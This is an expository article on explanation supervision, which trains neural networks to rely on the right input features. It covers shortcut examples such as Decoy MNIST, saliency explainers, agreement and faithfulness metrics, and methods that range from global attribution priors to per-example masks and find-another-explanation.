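# Levels of Guidance in Explanation Supervision of Neural Networks

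## What explanation supervision is and how its success is measured

Explanation supervision trains a neural network to rely on particular parts of an input, as well as to give the right answers. For example, a radiologist outlines the lesion in a scan, or a reader highlights the decisive phrases in a film review, and the training procedure penalizes the network when its output depends on something else. Researchers also call this approach explanation-guided learning or model guidance. Its main aim is to stop networks from relying on shortcuts, which are features that predict the label in the training data but not where people will use the model.

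Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, built Decoy MNIST, a dataset with a deliberate shortcut. They started from MNIST, a standard collection of small greyscale images of handwritten digits, and put a 4-by-4-pixel grey square in a randomly chosen corner of each image. In the training images, the square's brightness is $255 - 25y$ for the digit $y$, so the shade alone identifies the digit. Every 0 has a white square, every 3 a light grey one (180) and every 7 a dark grey one (80). In the test images, the shade is random. A small network with two hidden layers reached 99.6% accuracy on the training images and 55% on the test images. The same architecture reached 98% in training and 96% in testing on plain MNIST.

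The shortcut therefore raised the training score, which gave no sign of a problem. The usual safeguard, validating on held-out training data, also fails here because the held-out images contain the same informative squares. Only test images with scrambled squares expose the problem, and outside a purpose-built dataset nobody may know what to scramble. Ross and colleagues cite a less artificial case, a model that predicted readmission risk for pneumonia patients. It treated asthma as a sign of lower risk, although asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. This happened because hospitals had given patients with asthma better care, and the recorded outcomes reflected that care.

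### The training objective

If one network reads the digit and another reads the square, and both get the training labels right, ordinary training has no reason to prefer the first. Explanation supervision breaks the tie by adding terms to the loss, the quantity that training minimises. Gao, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *Going Beyond XAI*, a survey of the field, give a general objective with three terms. In slightly simplified notation it is

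$$\min_\theta \; L_{\text{pred}}\big(f(X), Y\big) \;+\; \alpha \, L_{\text{exp}}\big(g(f, X, Y),\, M\big) \;+\; \beta \, \Omega\big(g(f, X, Y)\big)$$

where $f$ is the network with parameters $\theta$, $X$ the inputs and $Y$ the correct labels. The explainer $g$ takes the network and an example and returns a saliency map, which has one importance score for each pixel, region or word. $M$ is the annotation mask, a marking, usually binary, of the parts that should or should not matter. The weights $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set how much the added terms count.

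The first term is the ordinary prediction loss, which falls as the network puts more probability on the correct labels. The second, the explanation loss, measures how far the saliency map is from the mask. For Decoy MNIST, the mask could mark the corner square as irrelevant, so any saliency there would increase this loss. The third term does not use a mask. It measures some general property of the saliency map, such as sparsity (few parts with high scores), so it encodes an assumption about explanations in general without specifying which pixels matter in a given image. A method can drop the second or third term by setting its weight to zero.

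Gradient descent can adjust the saliency map only through the network's parameters, so the explainer has to be differentiable, which rules out some popular ones. Gao and colleagues also count among the field's main difficulties that people draw masks of zeros and ones, while explainers return graded scores. A loss that pushes these scores to equal the mask may therefore train the network toward the wrong target.

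The idea is older than this formula and began with text. In *Using “Annotator Rationales” to Improve Machine Learning for Text Categorization*, Zaidan, Eisner and Piatko (2007) took 1,800 film reviews, and one of the team highlighted the phrases that justified each positive or negative label, an average of between eight and nine per review. For each of these phrases, which they called rationales, they made a contrast document by deleting the phrase from the review. They then trained a support vector machine, a linear model that separates two classes by as wide a margin as possible, with the added requirement that it classify the original review more confidently than the contrast document. Accuracy on 200 held-out reviews rose from 88.5% to 92.2%, but marking rationales roughly doubled the time per review for three of the four annotators they timed.

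Work on neural text classifiers followed, as DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019) recount in *ERASER*, a benchmark of seven text datasets with human rationales. In 2017, Ross and colleagues adapted the idea to any differentiable network by penalizing the network's gradients in regions marked as irrelevant. This penalty restored test accuracy on Decoy MNIST to the plain-MNIST level.

### Three explainers

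An input gradient is the derivative of the network's output with respect to each input. For an image, it measures how much the output would change if one pixel became slightly brighter. If a toy network's score were $3x_1 - 0.5x_2$, the gradient would be 3 for the first input and −0.5 for the second, and a map of absolute values would show the first as six times as important. In a real network, the gradient differs from image to image and describes only the effect of small changes. It can also shrink to almost nothing when an example lies far from the boundary between classes, because no small change affects the answer there.

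Input gradients are fast to compute. Ross and colleagues timed one explanation for a Decoy MNIST image at about 45 microseconds, against 1.54 seconds for LIME, an explainer that fits a simple model to the network's outputs on many altered copies of the input. These are rough laptop timings, but the gap is more than 30,000-fold, large enough that the imprecision matters little. An explanation loss needs fresh saliency maps throughout training, so an explainer that takes a second per image is nearly useless for this purpose.

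Grad-CAM, which Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) introduced in the paper of that name, starts from a late layer of the network instead of the pixels. It applies to convolutional networks, which turn an image into a stack of feature maps, coarse grids that each respond to some visual pattern. Let $A^k$ be the $k$-th feature map in the last convolutional layer and $y^c$ the network's score for class $c$. Grad-CAM first gives each feature map a weight, the average gradient of the class score over the map's $Z$ cells:

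$$w_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_i \sum_j \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A_{ij}^k}$$

It then adds up the feature maps with these weights and sets negative totals to zero, an operation that engineers call ReLU:

$$S^c = \text{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k w_k^c A^k\Big)$$

Suppose two feature maps have weights 2 and −1. A cell where their activations are 3 and 1 gets $2 \times 3 - 1 \times 1 = 5$. A cell with activations 1 and 4 gets −2, which is set to 0. Selvaraju and colleagues discard the negative values because those regions probably belong to other classes in the picture, and they found that the maps located objects less well without this step. The result has the same resolution as the feature maps, which is 14 by 14 cells in two networks that were standard at the time. A map this coarse can show which animal in a photo led to the answer "cat", but not whether the whiskers did.

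Attention weights are a different kind of thing, because the network computes them on its way to an answer. Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014), in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, used them in a translation network. Before the network produces output word $i$, it computes a score $e_{ij}$ for how well each source position $j$ fits. It turns the scores into weights that sum to one, and uses the weights to mix the vectors $h_j$ that represent the source positions:

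$$a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(e_{ij})}{\sum_k \exp(e_{ik})}, \qquad c_i = \sum_j a_{ij} h_j$$

Scores of 2, 1 and 0 give weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. In one example, the network translated "European Economic Area" into French and put most of the weight for "zone" on "Area", two words past the position it would otherwise have reached. A large weight on a position is weaker evidence about the word there than it looks, because each $h_j$ contains information about the whole sentence, with an emphasis on the words near word $j$. People still often read such weights as an explanation.

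Papers in this literature use "attention" for different things, so readers should check what each one means by it. Rao, Böhle and colleagues (2023), in *Studying How to Efficiently and Effectively Guide Models with Explanations*, use "attention maps" for the output of explainers such as Grad-CAM. *CAMAL* (2026) uses "attention" in the name of a method that trains on class activation maps, a family that includes Grad-CAM. Gao and colleagues say that they use "rationale", "attention" and "saliency maps" interchangeably. The difference matters for training because a loss on attention weights acts on numbers that the network uses to compute its answer, whereas a loss on a Grad-CAM map acts on a summary that an outside procedure computes. For this reason, it is best to use "attention" only for the weights.

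### Agreement with people

The most direct test of a saliency map is its overlap with what people marked, which papers call alignment or plausibility. Intersection over union (IoU) needs a yes-or-no map, so the researcher first picks a threshold and keeps the set $B$ of cells that score above it. With $M$ as the set of cells inside the mask,

$$\text{IoU} = \frac{|B \cap M|}{|B \cup M|}$$

Suppose an image has five cells with saliency scores of 5, 1, 3, 1 and 0, and a mask covers the first two. A threshold of 2 keeps the first and third cells. One cell is in both the kept set and the mask, and three are in at least one of them, so the IoU is 1/3. A threshold of 4 keeps only the first cell, and the IoU of the same map rises to 1/2. Rao and colleagues choose the threshold on held-out data, which at least makes the choice systematic.

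The energy pointing game (EPG) needs no threshold. An older test, the pointing game, checked whether the single brightest point of a map fell inside the box around the object, and *Score-CAM* (2019) extended it to the whole map. In the version that Rao and colleagues use, EPG is the share of all positive saliency that falls inside the mask. With $S^+_p$ for the positive part of the saliency at cell $p$,

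$$\text{EPG} = \frac{\sum_{p \in M} S^+_p}{\sum_{p} S^+_p}$$

In the five-cell example this is $(5 + 1)/10 = 0.6$. The score would still be 0.6 if the first cell had all 6 points and the second none, so EPG does not depend on how saliency is spread within the mask. That is an advantage when the mask is a rough rectangle, since a box around a bird includes a good deal of sky. EPG does depend on the size of the mask, so a perfectly flat map scores 0.6 on any mask that covers 60% of the image. *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel, 2026) uses a similar metric, Importance Mass, which also counts the absolute size of negative scores.

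### Faithfulness to the network

A saliency map is faithful if it reflects what changes the network's output. This does not depend on human markings, but people easily confuse faithfulness with agreement between the map and those markings. Gao and colleagues define faithfulness as staying true to the model's reasoning, but their example, a medical model whose explanations match experts' diagnostic reasoning, illustrates agreement instead.

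The standard tests delete things. Let $r$ be the parts of the input $x$ that the explainer ranks highest, $x \setminus r$ the input without them, and $f(\cdot)_j$ the probability the network gives to the class $j$ that it predicted for the full input. DeYoung and colleagues define

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = f(x)_j - f(x \setminus r)_j, \qquad \text{sufficiency} = f(x)_j - f(r)_j$$

Suppose the network is 90% sure that a review is negative. Without the highlighted words, its confidence falls to 30%, so comprehensiveness is 0.60. With only the highlighted words, it is 85% sure, so sufficiency is 0.05. Good explanations have high comprehensiveness but, confusingly, low sufficiency. Comprehensiveness scores explanations using the contrast documents that Zaidan and colleagues used to constrain a classifier during training.

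Both measures require a definite set $r$, but most explainers give graded scores. DeYoung and colleagues either keep as many top-scoring words as human annotators marked on average for that dataset, or average the result over several cutoffs, from the top 1% of words to the top 50%.

Comprehensiveness and sufficiency can both be hard to interpret. If a review contains two equally damning phrases and the map highlights only one, deleting that phrase may change nothing, so comprehensiveness is low even though the phrase is real evidence. Sufficiency can be negative. In *Learning from Sufficient Rationales*, Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2025) show a film-review sentence for which the human rationale, "the greatest family-oriented", makes the network more confident of the positive label than the full sentence does, presumably because the other words count towards the negative label. They suggest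 treating sufficiency as a measure of what the remaining context contributes. In their experiments with human rationales, BERT and ModernBERT, two language models of similar size, got scores of mostly opposite sign across the same datasets, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that sufficiency measures how informative a rationale is in itself.

Removing evidence from an input can leave a sentence reduced to four words or a photo with a hole in it. Such inputs are unlike anything in the training data, so the network may respond to the damage as well as to the missing evidence. Nobody can observe a network's reasons directly. The thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) concludes that every test of faithfulness is a proxy with its own assumptions, and that results can change with the task and the model.

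### Where agreement and faithfulness come apart

DeYoung and colleagues scored several explainers on the same trained networks, so any difference within a dataset comes from the explainer alone. They measured agreement by the area under the precision-recall curve, which is higher when the explainer ranks the human-marked words among the most important. The table shows three of their datasets: BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia passages), the film reviews, and e-SNLI (judging whether one sentence follows from another). Comprehensiveness is averaged over several cuts.

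| Source of importance scores | BoolQ: agreement | BoolQ: compr. | Reviews: agreement | Reviews: compr. | e-SNLI: agreement | e-SNLI: compr. |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | 0.525 | 0.010 | 0.417 | 0.129 | 0.395 | 0.105 |
| Input gradients | 0.072 | 0.024 | 0.385 | 0.142 | 0.416 | 0.180 |
| LIME | 0.073 | 0.028 | 0.280 | 0.187 | 0.513 | 0.437 |
| Random scores | 0.074 | 0.000 | 0.259 | 0.058 | 0.357 | 0.081 |

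On BoolQ, attention weights match human rationales seven times as well as input gradients do, yet deleting the words with the highest weights barely changes the output. This contrast is the largest but also the least reliable, because the network was poor at the task (an F1 score of 0.471, where 1 is perfect) and its output changed little whichever words were deleted. The film reviews are better evidence because that network scored 0.970. The order still reverses there, since LIME agrees least with people of the three explainers, but deleting the words it picks changes the output most. On e-SNLI, the two measures rank the explainers identically. Agreement with people therefore sometimes goes along with faithfulness, but nobody can infer one from the other.

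Decoy MNIST is an example of the opposite case. Ross and colleagues show a 7 that the network misclassified as a 3, and input gradients and LIME both highlight the grey square in the corner. A map concentrated on that square would have an EPG near zero when scored against a mask of the digit. But it would correctly show what the network relied on, and it is the map a developer would most want to see.

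This matters more for explanation supervision than for explanation in general, because the explanation loss usually rewards agreement directly. A rise in IoU or EPG after training shows that the optimiser changed the map as intended. Dembinsky and colleagues trained image classifiers on data with planted shortcuts, including a coloured square similar to the one in Decoy MNIST. Losses that act on the saliency map raised the share of saliency on the object by up to 14 percentage points on average, but raised accuracy on test images with the shortcut scrambled by at most 1.6 points.

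## Levels of guidance, from general priors to a mask for every example

A developer who wants a network to stop using a shortcut can give minimal or detailed guidance. They may require only that the network rely on few features, without specifying which, or they may outline the relevant region in each of several thousand training images. Gao and colleagues classify the methods by whether the guidance applies to the whole model or a single example, and by whether it includes a target explanation or specifies only a general property.

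### Global and local guidance

Global guidance concerns a network's overall use of features. For example, a requirement that the word "gay" never make a comment look toxic is global because it applies to every comment. Local guidance, such as an outline of the lesion in one scan, concerns the explanation of a single example. Both can take the form of supervision, which uses a target explanation, or regularisation, which does not. Gao and colleagues add another form of local guidance, explanation-guided data augmentation, which uses explanations to make new training inputs by strengthening the relevant parts of an example or masking them out. It can therefore work without an explanation loss.

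One common form of global supervision averages the explanations of all $N$ training examples and compares the result with a single target $m$:

$$L_{\text{exp}}\Big(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} g(f, X_i, Y_i),\; m\Big)$$

With a target for a feature's average importance, a person supplies one target instead of thousands, but the average can hide the feature's effects on individual examples. If a word adds 0.4 to the toxicity score of one comment and subtracts 0.4 from that of another, its average effect is zero, which meets a target of zero even though the word affects both comments. Gao and colleagues point out that the average also depends on the sample. If only 5 of 100 photographs contain a shortcut, an importance score of 0.6 in each of those 5 becomes an average of 0.03 across all 100.

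Some methods do not fit neatly into these categories. Liu and Avci (2019), in *Incorporating Priors with Feature Attribution on Text Classification*, set one target per word for a toxicity classifier and compared the word's score with that target separately in each comment, so the target is global but the training signal is local. Gao and colleagues describe this work with the averaged loss, although it involves no averaging. Erion, Janizek and colleagues (2019), in *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors*, penalised explanations for general properties such as roughness. The survey lists them under both global supervision and local regularisation, although none of their penalties has a target. It also groups methods that amplify the relevant parts of an input with one by Teso and colleagues that leaves those parts unchanged and perturbs everything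 else. It is usually more informative to describe a method by what a person specified and where the loss applies it.

### How tightly a method binds

Friedrich, Stammer and colleagues (2022), in *A Typology for Exploring the Mitigation of Shortcut Behavior*, describe a loop in which a person corrects a model's explanations during training. The "select" step picks the examples to show, "explain" produces a saliency map for each, "obtain" collects the person's correction, and "revise" feeds the correction back into training. They fit six methods into this loop. In their setup, all six methods select examples at random and collect a mask, so they differ only in the explainer and the "revise" step. Four penalise saliency in regions the person marked as wrong, one rewards saliency in regions marked as right, and the last extends the dataset with counterexamples in which the shortcut no longer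 goes with the label.

Penalising a wrong region discourages the network from using it but does not show which region to use instead. Rewarding a right region does not ensure that the network drops the shortcut, as Friedrich and colleagues point out. They also argue that people find it easier to say what is wrong than what is right, partly because the relevant region is usually a small part of an image. Matching a whole map, with high scores inside the mask and low scores outside, combines the penalty and the reward. It constrains the network most, so it depends most on the quality of the mask.

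Ross and colleagues chose to penalise input gradients on irrelevant features because zero is a sensible target for them. Nobody knows in advance how large the gradients on relevant features should be, and they can be small.

Removing a marked region, such as a caption, from the image is stricter than penalising its use, because a penalty only discourages the network from using it. Ross and colleagues prefer the penalty because masks are often imprecise. If an annotator's background mask covers part of the animal's ear, a penalised network can still use that part when it helps enough to outweigh the penalty.

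The share of annotated examples matters too, since an example without a mask adds nothing to the explanation loss. Ross and colleagues tested this on an artificial set of tiny images in which two rules both gave the right labels. Networks trained normally consistently learned the same rule. To make the network learn the other one, they had to annotate about 1,000 images, or 5% of the set. When every training batch included annotated images, 50 were enough (0.2%), so how often masks appear during training matters as well as how many there are.

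### One photograph at every level

Suppose a developer trains a network to tell horses from cows. Most of the horse photographs come from one agency, which prints a caption in the lower left corner, and many also show a fence. The network relies on the caption. One of these photographs shows a brown horse beside a fence, with the caption. The table lists what a person would have to supply at each level of guidance, and a flawed network that would still satisfy that guidance.

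| Guidance | What the person supplies | A wrong network that still complies |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse, smooth or stable explanations | The choice of property | One that reads only the caption |
| Copying another model's explanations | A trained model | One that reads the caption, if the other model does |
| One target for the whole model | "The lower left corner should never matter" | One that reads captions elsewhere, or the fence |
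| Correcting a summary in rules | Photographs that break a wrong rule, such as a cow with a caption | One with a mistake too fine for the rules to show |
| Finding another explanation | A choice among finished networks | One that reads the fence, if no candidate relies on the horse |
| Penalising a wrong region | An outline of the caption | One that reads the fence |
| Rewarding a right region | An outline of the horse | One that reads the horse and the caption |
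| Matching a whole map | An outline of the horse | One that goes by the brown coat |
| Altering the input | An outline of the caption, to cover or replace it | One that reads the fence |

General properties such as sparsity don't identify which feature is wrong. Sparsity may even make this network worse, because the caption is a small patch that always looks the same, while the horse is large and changes its pose. At the other extreme, even a perfect outline of the horse specifies only where the network should look, so the network can still rely on coat colour. The table also omits a weakness of every method that works through a saliency map. If the map is not faithful, the caption may still change the answer even when the map shows nothing there.

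### One target for the whole model

Liu and Avci trained a small convolutional network to recognise toxic comments on Wikipedia's discussion pages. With ordinary training, the network gave "I am gay" a toxicity probability of 0.915 and "I am straight" 0.085. They didn't want identity words by themselves to affect the prediction, so they made a list of these words and gave each a target attribution score of zero.

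Their explainer is integrated gradients. It starts from a baseline input $x'$ that stands for the absence of information, moves in a straight line to the real input $x$, and averages the gradient along the way:

$$\text{IG}_i(x, x') = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

This avoids a weakness of plain gradients, which can be zero even when the input affects the output. For example, if a function rises from 0 to 1 as its input goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat, its gradient at an input of 2 is zero. On the path from 0 to 2, the slope is 1 for the first half and 0 for the second, so the average is 0.5. Multiplying this average by the distance of 2 gives a score of 1, which equals the function's total rise. In general, the scores add up to the difference between the output for $x$ and the output for the baseline, a property called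 completeness.

The training objective adds the squared distance between each word's score $a_i$ and its target $t_i$ to the prediction loss:

$$L = L_{\text{pred}} + \lambda \sum_i (a_i - t_i)^2, \qquad t_i = \begin{cases} k & \text{if word } i \text{ is on the list} \\ a_i & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The target for a word not on the list is the word's own score, so the word adds nothing to the loss. With $k = 0$ for identity terms, the average score of "gay" on the test set fell from 0.272 to zero, and the two example sentences got probabilities of 0.141 and 0.144.

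Liu and Avci compared this with giving comments that contain identity terms more weight in training, and with replacing every identity term with the same placeholder. They tested on real comments and on sentences made from templates, such as "Being … is wonderful" (not toxic) and "I hate …" (toxic). In the table, AUC is the chance that a toxic sentence scores higher than a non-toxic one. The last column sums the absolute differences between each identity term's false-alarm rate and the overall rate, so zero means the rates are all equal. All figures are means of five runs.

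| Training | F1, all comments | F1, comments with identity terms | AUC, templates | Inequality in false alarms, templates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.728 | 0.692 | 0.885 | 2.77 |
| More weight on identity terms | 0.739 | 0.704 | 0.850 | 2.90 |
| Placeholder | 0.607 | 0.528 | 0.930 | 0.00 |
| Target of zero | 0.752 | 0.697 | 0.952 | 0.01 |

The placeholder guarantees equal treatment because it makes the terms identical to the network, but it also removes information needed for classification. The soft penalty comes almost as close to equal treatment and keeps that information. However, F1 hardly changed on real comments with identity terms. Those comments share the bias of the training data, so they are a poor test of whether the method removes it. Still, all the large gains come from artificial sentences. The method also slows training, from one minute to 30 with 50 steps along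 each path, and to six with 10 steps.

The same loss can push scores up. Liu and Avci gave a list of abusive words a target of 1 and trained on small fractions of the data. With 1% and 5% of the comments, accuracy was well above that of ordinary training, but the advantage shrank as the ordinary network learned the same words from more examples. When data were scarcest, a simple rule that flags any comment with a listed word did better than both networks, so much of the early gain may just come from the network learning the word list. A target of 1 is also awkward because the network's output is a probability. By completeness, the scores in one comment cannot add up to more than 1, so two abusive words can both reach the target only if other words count against toxicity.

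Using a single target for every example assumes that a feature means the same thing in all of them. Ross and colleagues object that in a nonlinear model many features matter only in the context of particular examples. Liu and Avci concede, for instance, that their classifier ignores an identity term even when someone uses it as an insult. The problem is worse for images, because a word keeps some of its meaning from one comment to the next, while the same pixel may show a hoof in one photograph and a caption in another. Global targets for pixels therefore make sense only when a shortcut always appears in the same place.

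### Attribution priors

Erion and colleagues dropped the targets for importance scores, which they call attributions. They use "attribution prior" for any penalty on a differentiable function of the attributions. It is a prior in the Bayesian sense, an assumption made before seeing the data about which explanations are likely. Their penalties encourage certain relations between features, such as neighbouring pixels having similar scores, whatever those scores are.

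They also replaced the explainer. Integrated gradients needs a baseline, and the usual choice for images is a black one. Since the formula multiplies by $x_i - x'_i$, every black pixel then gets a score of zero, so a black horse would seem not to matter. Expected gradients uses the training data $D$ as baselines instead and averages over them:

$$\text{EG}_i(x) = \mathop{\mathbb{E}}_{x' \sim D,\; \alpha \sim U(0,1)}\left[(x_i - x'_i)\,\frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\right]$$

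To estimate this, one draws another training image at random, picks a random point on the line between the two images, and multiplies the gradient there by the difference between them. A single draw per image gives a very noisy estimate, but Erion and colleagues found that it was enough for training on images, because the noise averages out over many steps. This adds one gradient calculation per step, where integrated gradients would add tens or hundreds.

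Their smoothness prior for images adds up the differences between the scores $\phi$ of adjacent pixels:

$$\Omega_{\text{pixel}} = \sum_{i,j} |\phi_{i+1,j} - \phi_{i,j}| + |\phi_{i,j+1} - \phi_{i,j}|$$

The network could lower the penalty just by shrinking its class scores. Halving them all leaves the predicted classes unchanged but also halves the importance scores and the differences between them. Erion and colleagues therefore divide each map by its standard deviation before applying the penalty.

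They tested this prior on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, by adding random noise to the test images. At high noise levels, the network with the prior was more than twice as accurate as the ordinary one, but its accuracy on clean images fell from 0.93 to 0.85. This trade-off arose because they accepted any penalty strength that kept accuracy within 10% of the ordinary network's. With a limit of 1%, clean accuracy was 0.925 and the gain in robustness was modest. The same penalty on plain input gradients also gave a modest gain. On this dataset, the better explainer therefore has an advantage only when the developer gives up a lot of accuracy on clean images.

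The graph prior brings in outside knowledge, and its results are more convincing. The task was to predict how the cancer cells of leukaemia patients respond to drugs, from the activity of the patients' genes. A public database says which genes interact, and the prior asks that interacting genes have similar importance:

$$\Omega_{\text{graph}} = \sum_{i,j} W_{ij}\,(\bar\phi_i - \bar\phi_j)^2$$

Here $W_{ij}$ is the strength of the link between genes $i$ and $j$, and $\bar\phi_i$ is the average size of gene $i$'s score over all samples. The data covered 218 patients and 145 drugs, and no patient appeared in both the training and the test set. Over ten retrainings, the prior improved predictions significantly ($p = 0.002$). The improvement disappeared when Erion and colleagues shuffled the links in the graph, so it came from the real links between genes rather than from smoothing in general.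 Neither extra training without the prior nor the same penalty on plain gradients improved predictions.

They also report that the genes the network ranked highest belonged to about 150 known biological pathways, compared with two for the ordinary network. This is weaker evidence because, as they acknowledge, a penalty that spreads importance across linked genes will produce such groups almost by construction.

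The sparsity prior uses the Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure inequality of income. For $p$ features it is

$$G = \frac{\sum_i \sum_j |\bar\phi_i - \bar\phi_j|}{2p\sum_i \bar\phi_i}$$

and training rewards a high value. The more common L1 penalty adds up absolute sizes, which does not always favour sparse models. With ten features, a model that gives one of them an importance of 1 has an L1 penalty of 1. A model that gives all ten an importance of 0.05 has a penalty of 0.5, so L1 prefers the model that uses everything. The Gini coefficient is 0.9 for the first model and 0 for the second.

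Erion and colleagues used this prior to predict ten-year survival from 35 medical measurements. They had records of 13,000 people but trained on only 100 at a time, repeating the experiment with 200 random draws. The prior gave sparser and more accurate models than the usual sparsity penalties. A Gini penalty on plain gradients and an L1 penalty on expected gradients each did significantly worse. With so few patients, a preference for few features is useful information. The prior would not have fixed the pneumonia model that predicted lower risk for patients with asthma, because asthma is a single feature and a sparse model can keep it.

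### Sparse, smooth and stable explanations

Simpler penalties for these properties existed earlier. The oldest form of global regularisation that Gao and colleagues discuss uses no saliency map and shrinks the weights that connect the inputs to the first layer. A feature drops out of the model when all its weights reach zero, but one with small nonzero weights may still have a large effect because later layers can amplify its signal.

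Another option is to penalise all input gradients equally, as if an annotator had marked every feature as irrelevant. Ross (2018), in *Training Machine Learning Models by Regularizing their Explanations*, a master's thesis, studies this objective, which Drucker and Le Cun had introduced in 1992:

$$L = L_{\text{pred}} + \lambda\,\lVert \nabla_x L_{\text{pred}} \rVert_2^2$$

The network still has to classify the training data, so it cannot ignore its input entirely, but small changes to the input now have less effect. This should help against adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a network fail. Ross found that networks trained with the penalty resisted examples made to fool other networks, often better than networks trained on adversarial examples did. They were less resistant to examples made to fool them specifically.

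The remaining mistakes were also easier to understand. In a small pilot study, 11 people looked at handwritten digits that an attack had altered until the network gave a chosen wrong answer. People agreed with the wrong answer in 16.4% of cases for the penalised network, against 2.0% for an ordinary network, so the attack sometimes had to turn the image into a different digit. The differences in how reasonable the mistakes seemed to people fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

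Ross also reports where such penalties fail. An L1 penalty on gradients, meant to make them sparse, did not make image classifiers' gradients much sparser than the squared penalty did. Ross suggests that pixel-level sparsity may be neither achievable nor desirable for complex images. When a gradient penalty is much larger than the prediction loss, training starts to drive gradients to zero in regions near the edge of the data, which lowers the penalty without making the classifier simpler. Penalising second derivatives, which measure how fast the gradients change, avoided this on a toy problem, but calculating them exactly multiplies the computation by the number of inputs.

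Stability means that similar inputs should have similar explanations. Gao and colleagues describe a penalty by Plumb and colleagues for networks that people explain with a simple linear model $l$ fitted around each input. It has two parts, both averaged over inputs $X'$ near the original $X$:

$$\Omega = \mathbb{E}\big[(l(X') - f(X'))^2\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[\lVert g(f, X) - g(f, X')\rVert_2^2\big]$$

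The first part is small when the linear model predicts the network's output well, and the second is small when the explanation changes little between neighbours. When both are small, the network is easier to explain, whatever it relies on. Wu and colleagues had the same aim and trained networks that a shallow decision tree can imitate. The tree's depth is not differentiable, so they trained a second network to estimate it from the first network's parameters and penalised the estimate.

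### Copying another model's explanations

A trained model can produce a saliency map for every example with very little computation. Explanation distillation uses these maps as targets, so it gives as much guidance per example as a full set of human masks, though nobody has checked the maps. Gao and colleagues describe a method in which Zeng and colleagues penalise the squared distance between a network's explanations and those of a version trained to withstand adversarial examples. Singh and colleagues use one term to keep each class's map close to that of a pretrained model and another to penalise overlap between the maps of different classes. If horses and fences often appear together, the second term pushes the network to use different regions for the two.

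The new network may inherit the pretrained model's errors. Gao and colleagues call this negative transfer and give the example of a pretrained model that relies on an object's surroundings. A model trained on the same agency's photographs would lead the new network to rely on captions more strongly than labels alone would, because the explanation loss would reward saliency on the caption. Distillation can therefore transfer good behavior from a model that someone has already examined, but it cannot be used to check whether that behavior is good.

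### Editable rules

Instead of thousands of saliency maps, a person can inspect a short summary of the whole network. Popordanoska, Kumar and Teso (2020), in *Machine Guides, Human Supervises*, approximate a classifier $f$ with a set of if-then rules $r$ and choose the rules that minimise

$$D(f, r) + \lambda\,\Omega(r)$$

where $D$ measures how often the rules and the classifier disagree and $\Omega$ how complicated the rules are. One rule from a medical dataset predicts death for hepatitis patients between 38.5 and 48.5 years old whose level of alkaline phosphatase, a liver enzyme, is above 73. A doctor can judge such a rule quickly. In these experiments there were usually 5 to 30 rules, against hundreds or thousands of examples.

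The supervisor looks for a wrong rule and supplies an example that contradicts it. The system adds the example to the training data, retrains the classifier and extracts new rules. Gao and colleagues classify this as global supervision, although it uses no explanation loss, and Friedrich and colleagues' terms would count it as a change to the dataset. Other tools in the survey let users replace the model with the edited rules, or correct the model's output without retraining.

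The case for a global summary rests on what Popordanoska and colleagues call narrative bias. A model that chooses which examples to show tends to choose those where its predictions are uncertain, so the supervisor never sees its confident mistakes. In their example, 100 red points form 25 small clusters scattered among 941 blue points. A classifier that selected the points where it was least certain kept selecting from the red clusters it had already found, and after 140 queries it still missed the others. A person who saw only those examples, with sensible explanations, would have thought that the model worked. A supervisor guided by the rules found most of the clusters.

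That supervisor was simulated. *Toward Machine-Guided, Human-Initiated Explanatory Interactive Learning* (Popordanoska, Kumar and Teso, 2020) describes an earlier version that used clusters instead of rules. In its optimistic case, the simulated supervisor went straight to the cluster with the most mistakes, which a real person would first have to recognise from a description.

A summary also hides whatever it leaves out, and Popordanoska and colleagues bound the resulting error. Suppose the rules never disagree with the classifier they summarise on more than a share $\rho$ of cases. Even if the supervisor corrects them until they match the rules for a perfect classifier, the network is only guaranteed to err on at most $2\rho$ of cases, because each of the two summaries may be off by $\rho$. Rules that match their classifier on 95% of cases therefore allow errors on up to 10%. Rules also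 need features that people can name. The experiments used tables with up to 30 columns, and a rule about captions is possible only if someone has defined "caption" as a feature.

### Finding another explanation

All these methods require someone to say before training what a good explanation looks like. Ross and colleagues also propose a procedure, "find-another-explanation", that postpones this judgement until after training. It trains several networks that rely on different features, and an expert then chooses among them.

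The first network trains normally. The procedure then marks, for each training example, the inputs with the largest gradients, typically those at least 0.67 times as large as the largest one. This selects some 2 to 5% of the inputs. A second network trains with a penalty on its gradients at the marked positions, so it has to find another way to the right answers. The procedure adds the second network's largest gradients to the marks and trains a third. With $M_c$ for the marking step at cutoff $c$ and $\theta_t$ for the parameters of network $t$, the marks develop as

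$$A_0 = 0, \qquad A_1 = M_c[\theta_0], \qquad A_2 = M_c[\theta_1] \cup A_1, \qquad \dots$$

The process stops when accuracy falls or the explanations no longer change.

On the tiny artificial images with two valid rules, this worked as intended. In one class, the four corner pixels shared a colour and the three middle pixels of the top row all differed in colour, while in the other class neither was true. The first network used the corners, the second used the top row, and the third did no better than chance because no rule was left. On Decoy MNIST, one repetition restored test accuracy to the level of plain MNIST, although the procedure had no information about the grey squares. Ross and colleagues also joined measurements of flowers to unrelated measurements of breast tumours, so that either set predicted the label, and then removed the flower data from the test set. The first network relied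 heavily on the flower data. Later networks had lower training accuracy but higher test accuracy.

The procedure can fail if the first network uses everything. In the thesis, Ross gives the example of two classes in opposite corners of a plane, which either coordinate alone could separate. The first network draws a diagonal boundary, so both coordinates have large gradients and both get marked. Every later network then has a uniform penalty and no reason to differ. Ross's remedy is to train the networks together and penalise the similarity of their gradients $v$ and $w$:

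$$\text{sim}(v, w) = \frac{(v^\top w)^2}{(v^\top v)(w^\top w) + \epsilon}$$

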